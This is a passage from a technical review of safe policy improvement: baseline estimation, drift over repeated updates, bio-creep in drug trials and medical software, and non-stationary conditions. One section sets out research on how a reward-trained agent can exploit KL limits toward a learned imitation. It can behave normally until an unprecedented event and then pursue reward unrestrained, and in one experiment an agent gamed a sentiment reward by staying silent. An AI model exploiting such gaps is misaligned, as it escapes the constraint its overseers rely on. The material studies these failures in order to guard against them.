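No setting of the algorithm can remove this term. Otherwise, as Simão and colleagues point out, someone could take an empty dataset, pretend that an optimal policy had produced it, and obtain a guarantee of doing as well as that policy. The term depends on the number of episodes rather than steps because later states in an episode depend on earlier ones, so it would still be very large with a million steps from ten episodes. The proof also relies on an informal argument that the estimated baseline, because it was computed from the logs, must resemble them at least as closely as it would if the two were independent.

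The experiments were more encouraging than the bound. On random problems with 50 states, the estimated baseline performed slightly worse than the true one when data were scarce, and its worst 1% of runs were much worse. Once the logs held around 100 episodes, SPIBB was about as reliable with the estimate as with the true baseline.

A simulated helicopter with continuous states was harder. There, a neural network learned to imitate the baseline. The table gives the share of 1,000 runs in which the new policy beat the true baseline's average reward:

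| Method | Known baseline, 3,000 steps | Imitated baseline, 3,000 steps | Known baseline, 10,000 steps | Imitated baseline, 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIBB | 92.8% | 58.2% | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Soft-SPIBB | 99.0% | 76.0% | 100% | 99.6% |

With the smaller logs, not knowing the baseline raised Soft-SPIBB's failure rate from 1% to 24%. With 10,000 steps, the difference almost disappeared. An ordinary network that ignored the baseline succeeded in 0.1% of runs on the smaller logs and 7.6% on the larger ones, so even a rough imitation of the baseline was far better than none. These results come from one simulator, where a single fixed policy produced all the logs.

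Hospital records usually mix the decisions of many people. Satija and colleagues assume a single known baseline and leave logs from several unknown policies to future work. Averaging different people's decisions can produce a policy that none of them follows. Suppose one doctor gives a drug on both days of a two-day treatment, another gives it on neither, and each treats half of the patients. Giving the drug on only one day harms 20% of patients, but neither doctor does this, so the logs contain no such harm. If the baseline is estimated without accounting for the doctor or the previous day's treatment, the estimated policy has a 0.5 probability of giving the drug each day. Under that policy, half of the patients would receive it on only one day, and 10% of all patients would be harmed. Including the previous day's treatment in the state would solve the problem here, but an analyst has to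 know that it matters.

*Conservative State Value Estimation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves its guarantee relative to the policy implied by the data. In the two-doctor example, that guarantee would allow a harm rate of 10% even though neither doctor harms anyone.

An average baseline also sets a low standard for some patients. If five clinicians with equal caseloads cause harm in 4%, 8%, 10%, 12% and 16% of cases, the average is 10%. A new policy with a rate of 9% meets the relative limit, but replacing all five clinicians with it would raise the rate of harm for patients of the best two. An analyst can test each clinician's patients separately if there are enough records.

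### Staying close to an imitation

An imitation that is accurate on the data can still be a poor safeguard. Developers of language models commonly train a model to earn reward while penalising departures from a base model that learned to predict human text. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this penalty may not keep a capable system close to what the humans would do.

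The usual measure of closeness is the KL divergence:

KL(new ‖ base) = Σ new(a) × ln( new(a) / base(a) )

It is large when the new policy often does something that the base policy almost never does, and infinite when the base policy never does it. This makes it a good safeguard if the base policy is the trusted policy itself.

A policy can be close to an imitation of a trusted person without being close to the person. Suppose that the trusted person never takes action X, the imitation takes it with probability 1%, and the new policy is identical to the imitation. The new policy's divergence from the imitation is zero, and the trusted person's divergence from the imitation is only 0.01, but the new policy's divergence from the trusted person is infinite. Even a policy that always took X would have a divergence from the imitation of only ln 100, or about 4.6, so a budget of 5 would allow it.

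More demonstrations help, but mainly with the wrong quantity, KL(expert ‖ imitation). *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) proves a bound on it that tightens as the number of demonstrations grows. A small value means that the imitation gives a reasonable probability to everything the expert does, but it can still give some probability to things the expert would never do.

Cohen and colleagues show that this matters most in new situations. They study an idealised Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about how the trusted person behaves and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. The argument has four steps:

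1. Take any hypothesis that fits the person's past behaviour.
2. Construct another that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, and from then on pursues reward without restraint.
3. Both hypotheses fit the records equally well, so no amount of past data can favour one over the other.
4. The imitator therefore keeps some weight on the second hypothesis, and an agent trained for reward can exploit it.

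If the change of behaviour takes 20 extra bits to describe, the second hypothesis has about a millionth of the first one's weight. Switching to the unrestrained behaviour then uses about 14 units of divergence (20 × ln 2) in total, however long the agent continues. More training data helps only by making simple, unprecedented events rarer, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly.

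They also experimented with Mixtral, an open language model. An agent trained from it wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, while the original model wrote the student's. The agent earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. They limited the agent's total divergence from the original model to 10 in some runs and 20 in others.

With a budget of 20, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, and an empty reply scored 0.5 for being neutral. The agent used much of its budget early on to establish this pattern, after which staying silent used little more. With a budget of 10, it moved partway toward the same behavior. Comparing transcripts, GPT-3.5-turbo preferred the original model's teacher to the trained one 85% of the time with a budget of 10 and 89% with a budget of 20.

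A divergence of 10 corresponds to odds of roughly 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even that share of real teachers would keep answering a student with silence, so the agent had probably moved further from real behaviour than its budget suggested. The experiment supports the claim that an imitation allows simple behaviour that people would not show. It does not demonstrate the catastrophic case, because silence is only unhelpful. The theorem also concerns an ideal imitator that no computer can run.

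The objection applies to guarantees that depend on closeness to a learned imitation. If the baseline is software with recorded probabilities, the operator can measure closeness to the baseline itself. For example, a company that updates a chatbot can compare the new version with the one already in use. The old version may have learned to imitate people, but the company has direct experience of how much harm it causes. That experience is still little reassurance about situations that have not yet come up.

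Changing the distance measure does not solve the problem. Total variation distance, which adds up absolute differences in probability, treats an increase from 0% to 1% the same as one from 50% to 51%. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total variation limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the flawed reward, even if the base policy is a perfect copy of the trusted one. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* suggested comparing high-level summaries of behaviour, in which a persistently silent teacher might stand out. Nobody has tested whether this works as a safeguard.

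Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator that asks for help. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns:

| | Treat | Wait | Action X | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | |
| Pessimistic imitator | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |

If the true description of the trusted person is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than that person would. So any policy within a given divergence of the imitator is within the same divergence of the person. An earlier theorem shows that the imitator asks for help less often as it learns.

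This repairs the guarantee in theory, but someone must be available to answer. Keeping the system close to human behaviour may also prevent it from finding better methods than people use. The pessimistic imitator is impossible to compute exactly. Cohen and colleagues suggest approximating it with several models, but hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the models might all miss the same plausible hypothesis.

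## Repeated updates and changing conditions

Each certificate described so far covers a single policy replacement. When an operator keeps improving a system, each certified policy goes into use, produces the next logs and usually becomes the baseline for the next test. Small allowances can then add up, and conditions may change between sets of logs.

### Slack and error add up

Let π₀ be the original policy and π_k the policy after k updates. If every certificate is correct and allows slack ζ above the previous policy's cost, then

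J(π_k) ≤ J(π₀) + k × ζ

With a slack of 0.005, ten correct certificates allow the cost to rise from 0.10 to 0.15. In the two-action example, this happens if each update makes the policy play B five percentage points more often, from 20% at the start to 70% after ten updates. If B earns more reward, an algorithm that maximises reward will shift the policy towards B.

The actual drift is slower than the maximum, because a policy that uses all the slack passes its test only 5% of the time. The first update has a 50% chance of passing if it raises cost by about 0.0033 with 1,000 test records, or by about 0.0048 with 100,000. Longer logs make each certificate more precise but also bring the drift closer to its maximum.

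Setting the slack to zero permits no drift, but tests can still pass a policy they should reject. If each test makes this error with probability at most δ, the chance of at least one error in k tests is at most kδ, or 50% for ten tests at δ = 0.05. The 2015 paper by Thomas and colleagues gave the limit as 2δ, however many rounds the algorithm ran. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this to the smaller of kδ and 1.

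The corrected figure comes from Boole's inequality, which adds up the tests' error probabilities. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one error would be 1 − (1 − δ)^k, or about 40% for ten tests. But they share training data, and Thomas leaves open whether the lower figure still holds.

In these formulas, k is the number of tests, including those that candidates fail. A company that tests one candidate a week at δ = 0.05 has no overall guarantee after 20 weeks, even if it adopted only two candidates. To keep the total error probability at or below 5% over ten tests, it can run each at δ = 0.005, which takes about 2.5 times as many records per test. For a series with no planned end, it can allow 2.5% for the first test, 1.25% for the second and so on, so that the total never exceeds 5%. The tenth test then needs about 5.6 times as many records as a single test at 5%.

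### The choice of reference

The operator can compare each candidate's cost with that of the latest policy, that of the original policy or a fixed limit. Suppose both actions cause harm 10% of the time. The original policy played B 20% of the time. After several updates, the latest policy plays B 80% of the time, and it produced the current logs. The candidate would play B 90% of the time. All three policies have an expected cost of 0.10.

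| Requirement on the candidate's cost | Test records for an even chance | Highest cost after ten correct certificates |
|---|---|---|
| At most 0.005 above the latest policy's | about 680 | 0.15 |
| At most 0.105 | about 10,400 | 0.105 |
| At most 0.005 above the original policy's | about 33,000 | 0.105 |

The latest policy is the easiest to test against because it acts much like the candidate, so most of the noise in a paired estimate cancels. The original policy now acts very differently from both, so estimating its cost from the new logs requires large weights. If the latest policy has stopped taking an action that the original would take, the new logs lack the data needed to estimate the original's cost today. A fixed limit avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on what the original policy would have done.

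Dividing the slack among the updates also limits the total drift. Ten updates with a slack of 0.0005 each could raise cost by at most 0.005 in total. But each update would need about 68,000 records, twice as many as comparing the candidate directly with the original policy.

If each new policy is compared with the latest one and no slack is allowed, the cost limit can fall but never rise. Once an update has cut the cost from 0.10 to 0.09, no later policy may exceed 0.09, even for a large gain in reward. A comparison with the original policy would allow a later policy to return to 0.10.

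Thomas and colleagues faced this choice in Daedalus, the repeated version of their 2015 algorithm. In each round, Daedalus runs the certified policy with the highest predicted reward, adds the new episodes to the training and test sets, and tests one new candidate. The user may move the performance floor between rounds, for example to the estimated performance of the best policy so far. In their experiments, Thomas and colleagues kept the floor at the initial policy's estimated performance. They consider this appropriate for persuading someone to let an algorithm tune a currently fixed system, because it limits the risk of performing worse than the initial policy. However, any error in that one estimate carries over to every later test.

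Daedalus discards its test set whenever it adopts a new policy. The experiments used Daedalus2, a variant that keeps it. The larger test set gives tighter bounds, but its records have already influenced which policy ran next, and so the data used to find the next candidate. The guarantee therefore covers only the period up to the first change of policy. Daedalus2 still made no errors on a small grid problem or on a marketing problem based on a large company's data. On Mountain Car its error rate was below 0.6%, against a permitted 5%. These simulations suggest that reusing test data does little harm, at least when the performance floor is fixed.

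### Bio-creep in clinical trials

Medical researchers face a similar problem. When an effective treatment exists, giving patients a placebo may be unethical, so a non-inferiority trial compares the new treatment with the standard one. The new treatment passes if the trial rules out that it is worse by more than a set margin, which corresponds to the slack. If each treatment that passes becomes the standard for the next trial, effectiveness can decline from trial to trial, which is called bio-creep.

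Fleming (2008), in *Current issues in non-inferiority trials*, shows how a wide margin can let a worse drug pass. If the standard antibiotic cures 80% of patients, a new one that cures only 70% has an 18% chance of passing a 300-patient trial with a margin of 15 percentage points, even though it leaves 50% more patients uncured. Fleming warns that ineffective drugs could reach the market after two or three generations of such trials.

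His example is antifungal drugs for patients with fever and a low white blood cell count. The first drug was approved in the 1970s on the basis of trials with fewer than 100 patients, which gave no reliable evidence of benefit. The second had the same success rate as the first, 49%. The third, voriconazole, succeeded in 23.7% of patients, against 30.1% for the second, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 12 points worse to 0.1 points worse. An advisory committee of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found this evidence inadequate in 2001. Under a 15-point margin, voriconazole would have passed, and an even weaker fourth drug could then have passed when compared with voriconazole.

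Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated chains of trials and found bio-creep rare, except when the standard treatment's effect changed from one trial to the next. This is only partly reassuring for policy learning, because new drugs may turn out better or worse than the old ones, whereas an algorithm that gains reward by causing more harm will push cost towards the limit at every update.

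Regulators focus on the size of the margin and the choice of comparator. According to *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation of Treatment*, a 2014 study of registered and published trials, US and European guidance is that a new treatment should keep part of the standard treatment's effect, typically at least half, and that any loss should be clinically acceptable. If the two requirements give different margins, the narrower one applies.

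The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has since drafted its *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) to replace its older guidance. Consultation on the draft ended in May 2026. Under the draft, researchers should set the margin before the trial. For example, if earlier trials put a standard drug's benefit over placebo between 10 and 16 points, a margin of 4 preserves at least 6 of the 10 points that are reasonably certain. When the aim is to show that a new treatment is not unacceptably worse than the standard, the margin also needs a clinical justification. Researchers should not choose a margin just because a trial of feasible size can meet it.

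The EMA also says that the comparator should usually be the best treatment available. It warns that old trials of a comparator may no longer be reliable guides because other aspects of care have since changed. *A victim of its own progress*, a 2026 paper on migraine prevention, recommends basing margins at least partly on the comparator's original placebo-controlled trials, so that losses do not build up unnoticed across generations of drugs.

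For policies, this advice suggests choosing the slack based on the total extra harm people would accept, and keeping a fixed point of comparison. An operator who instead picks whatever slack the next set of logs can certify repeats the mistake the EMA warns against.

### Successive changes to medical software

Bio-creep is a more pressing concern for software than for drugs because developers can change software much more often. *AEGIS*, a 2026 paper on regulating adaptive medical AI, reports that the FDA had cleared or authorised over 1,500 medical devices with machine learning by June 2026. Manufacturers generally lock these systems once they are on the market. Under FDA guidance from August 2025, a manufacturer can specify in advance which changes it may make and what criteria those changes must meet.

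In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated several such criteria for diagnostic software. They measured sensitivity (the share of sick patients that the software identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy patients that it clears). A new version was acceptable if it was better on at least one measure and no more than five percentage points worse on either.

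In one simulation, each proposed version gained 1.25 points on one measure and lost 2.5 on the other, alternating which measure improved. Every step was acceptable on its own, but together the steps made the software worse on both. In another simulation, proposals improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between 10 rounds of decline and 10 of improvement.

| Reference for each new version | Final sensitivity, steady decline | Final sensitivity, rise and then alternation |
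|---|---|---|
| No changes allowed | 0.788 | 0.697 |
| Latest approved version | 0.715 | 0.801 |
| Original version | 0.779 | 0.749 |
| Every previously approved version | 0.778 | 0.799 |

In the first simulation, comparing each new version with the latest one produced bio-creep, and specificity also fell from 0.787 to 0.719. Comparing each new version with the original prevented this but did worse in the second simulation, because once the software had improved, a new version could lose much of the gain and still be acceptable compared with the original.

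Feng and colleagues' rule, in the last row, avoided both problems. It tests a new version against all approved versions from oldest to newest and stops at the first failure, so each test can use the full error allowance for that version. It also limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 rounds. However, it slows progress. When each proposal was four points better than the current version, average sensitivity over the whole period was 0.753 under this rule and 0.771 under comparison with the latest version.

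The limit on bad approvals covers a finite window because an allowance that had to last forever would eventually run out. Feng and colleagues conclude that none of their fully automatic rules can control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the improvement. They suggest a thorough expert review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

These results show how the reference affects drift, but they understate how hard it is to keep an old one. Diagnostic software only makes predictions, so researchers can run every version on the same patients and compare the answers. A treatment policy changes what happens to the patient, and the logs record only the result of the treatment that was chosen. Testing a treatment policy against all its predecessors would therefore involve the same large weights as the comparison with the original policy in the two-action example.

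### When conditions change

Feng and colleagues also tried simulations in which accuracy rose and fell over time. Their rule still worked when all versions rose and fell together, but it sometimes approved a worse version that was temporarily better than the current one. Sensitivity ended at 0.633, when the original version would have had 0.773. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that such rules control errors only if the data come from the same distribution throughout.

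The same distinction matters for cost limits. In the original two-action example, the baseline costs 0.10 and the new policy 0.09. Three changes in the harm rates have different effects:

| Change | Baseline's cost | New policy's cost | Fixed limit of 0.10 | Relative limit, no slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.09 | met | met |
| Both actions become 2 points more harmful | 0.12 | 0.11 | broken | met |
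| Action A rises from 8% to 20% | 0.196 | 0.198 | broken | broken |

When background risk rises for everyone, the new policy exceeds the fixed limit even though it is still safer than the baseline, so going back to the baseline would increase the risk further. The relative guarantee holds as long as the change affects both policies alike, but in this example it fails once A becomes more harmful than B.

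If a baseline-relative limit allows a fixed amount of slack, a change in harm rates can break it. For example, a policy with a cost of 0.105 is within a slack of 0.005 when the baseline's cost is 0.10. If all harm rates double, the gap grows to 0.01 and exceeds the slack, but the policy would still meet a proportional limit of 5% above the baseline.

A relative guarantee can also hold when neither policy is acceptable any longer. Fleming gives the example of vancomycin, an antibiotic to which some bacteria have become resistant. A trial among patients with resistant infections might find a new drug as good as vancomycin because both are ineffective. A fixed limit would reveal this problem. An operator who uses only a relative limit needs some other way to notice that harm has become too common.

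Gradual change can also cause the test to pass a policy that has become more harmful than the baseline. Suppose the new policy starts out causing 0.02 less harm than the baseline, but its advantage shrinks steadily until it causes 0.01 more. It averages 0.005 less harm over the whole period. With the same noise as in the original example, it would have an even chance of passing a paired zero-slack test with about 1,070 records. Using only the latest records reduces this error but leaves less data.

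### Certifying future performance

In *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020) address changing conditions by forecasting. They require that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy will perform at least as well as a known safe policy in a specified future episode. The safe policy's future performance is also unknown, so their algorithm, SPIN, forecasts the performance of both policies.

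No method can do this if the world may change arbitrarily. A natural assumption is that the environment changes only a little from one episode to the next, but Chandak and colleagues show that this is too weak. If the probabilities of the next state shift by at most ε_P per episode and average rewards by at most ε_R, performance can still change in one episode by as much as

γ × R_max / (1 − γ)² × ε_P + ε_R / (1 − γ)

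where γ is the discount factor and R_max is the largest size of a reward. With γ = 0.99, rewards between −1 and 1, ε_P = 0.001 and no change in rewards, that is about 10 per episode on a scale from −100 to 100. They therefore assume directly that each policy's performance follows a smooth curve over time.

SPIN chooses a candidate on a training set, then tests it on the remaining data as follows:

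1. Use importance weights to estimate how the candidate would have performed in each past episode.
2. Fit a smooth curve, made of sine and cosine waves, to these estimates and extend it to the future episode.
3. Keep or flip the sign of each estimate's distance from the curve at random, fit a new curve, and repeat many times to see how much the forecast varies.
4. Do the same for the safe policy.
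5. Adopt the candidate only if the lower bound on its forecast is above the upper bound on the safe policy's, with an error allowance of δ/2 for each bound.

An ordinary test that assumes stable conditions is equivalent to fitting a horizontal line in step 2. SPIN uses two separate bounds, which probably wastes data, as it did in the insulin study. Fitting the curve to paired differences instead would cancel fluctuations that affect both policies.

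Chandak and colleagues tested SPIN on a simulated recommender system whose user's interests changed with the seasons. The permitted failure rate was 5%. The table gives the share of cases in which each algorithm did worse than the safe policy, averaged over 1,000 settings:

| Algorithm | No change | Slow change | Faster change | Fastest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 0% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 6.6% |
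| Safety test that assumes stable conditions | 0% | 19.8% | 15.3% | 11.9% |
| Forecasts without a safety test | 9.4% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 38.6% |

The test that assumed stable conditions failed most often when change was slow, because its estimates were then precise enough for it to adopt policies that were about to become worse. Faster change made the estimates noisier, so the test more often kept the safe policy. SPIN also improved on the safe policy more than this test did whenever conditions changed, but less when they were stable.

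SPIN's failure rate went slightly over 5% at the higher speeds. Its confidence intervals become exact only as the amount of data grows without limit, and it reuses test records from one update to the next. In a second simulation, a diabetes patient's sensitivity to insulin changed over time in a way that did not quite fit the smooth-curve assumption, and SPIN still kept its failure rate near the target. The results from these two simulators are encouraging, but the choice of curve is still a judgement about the future that can be only partly checked against past data.

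The method does not cover sudden jumps, such as damage to a robot, or changes that the policy itself causes, such as a recommender system gradually changing its users' tastes. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) covers changes caused by the system's own actions, outside changes, and both together, but assumes that the way conditions change stays the same. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (2025) estimates and improves a policy's future value when both the mix of situations and the rewards change. Its method outperformed earlier ones in experiments on synthetic data and real recommendation data. Both papers focus on making forecasts more accurate, so an operator would still need a test with a stated δ to turn those forecasts into a certificate.
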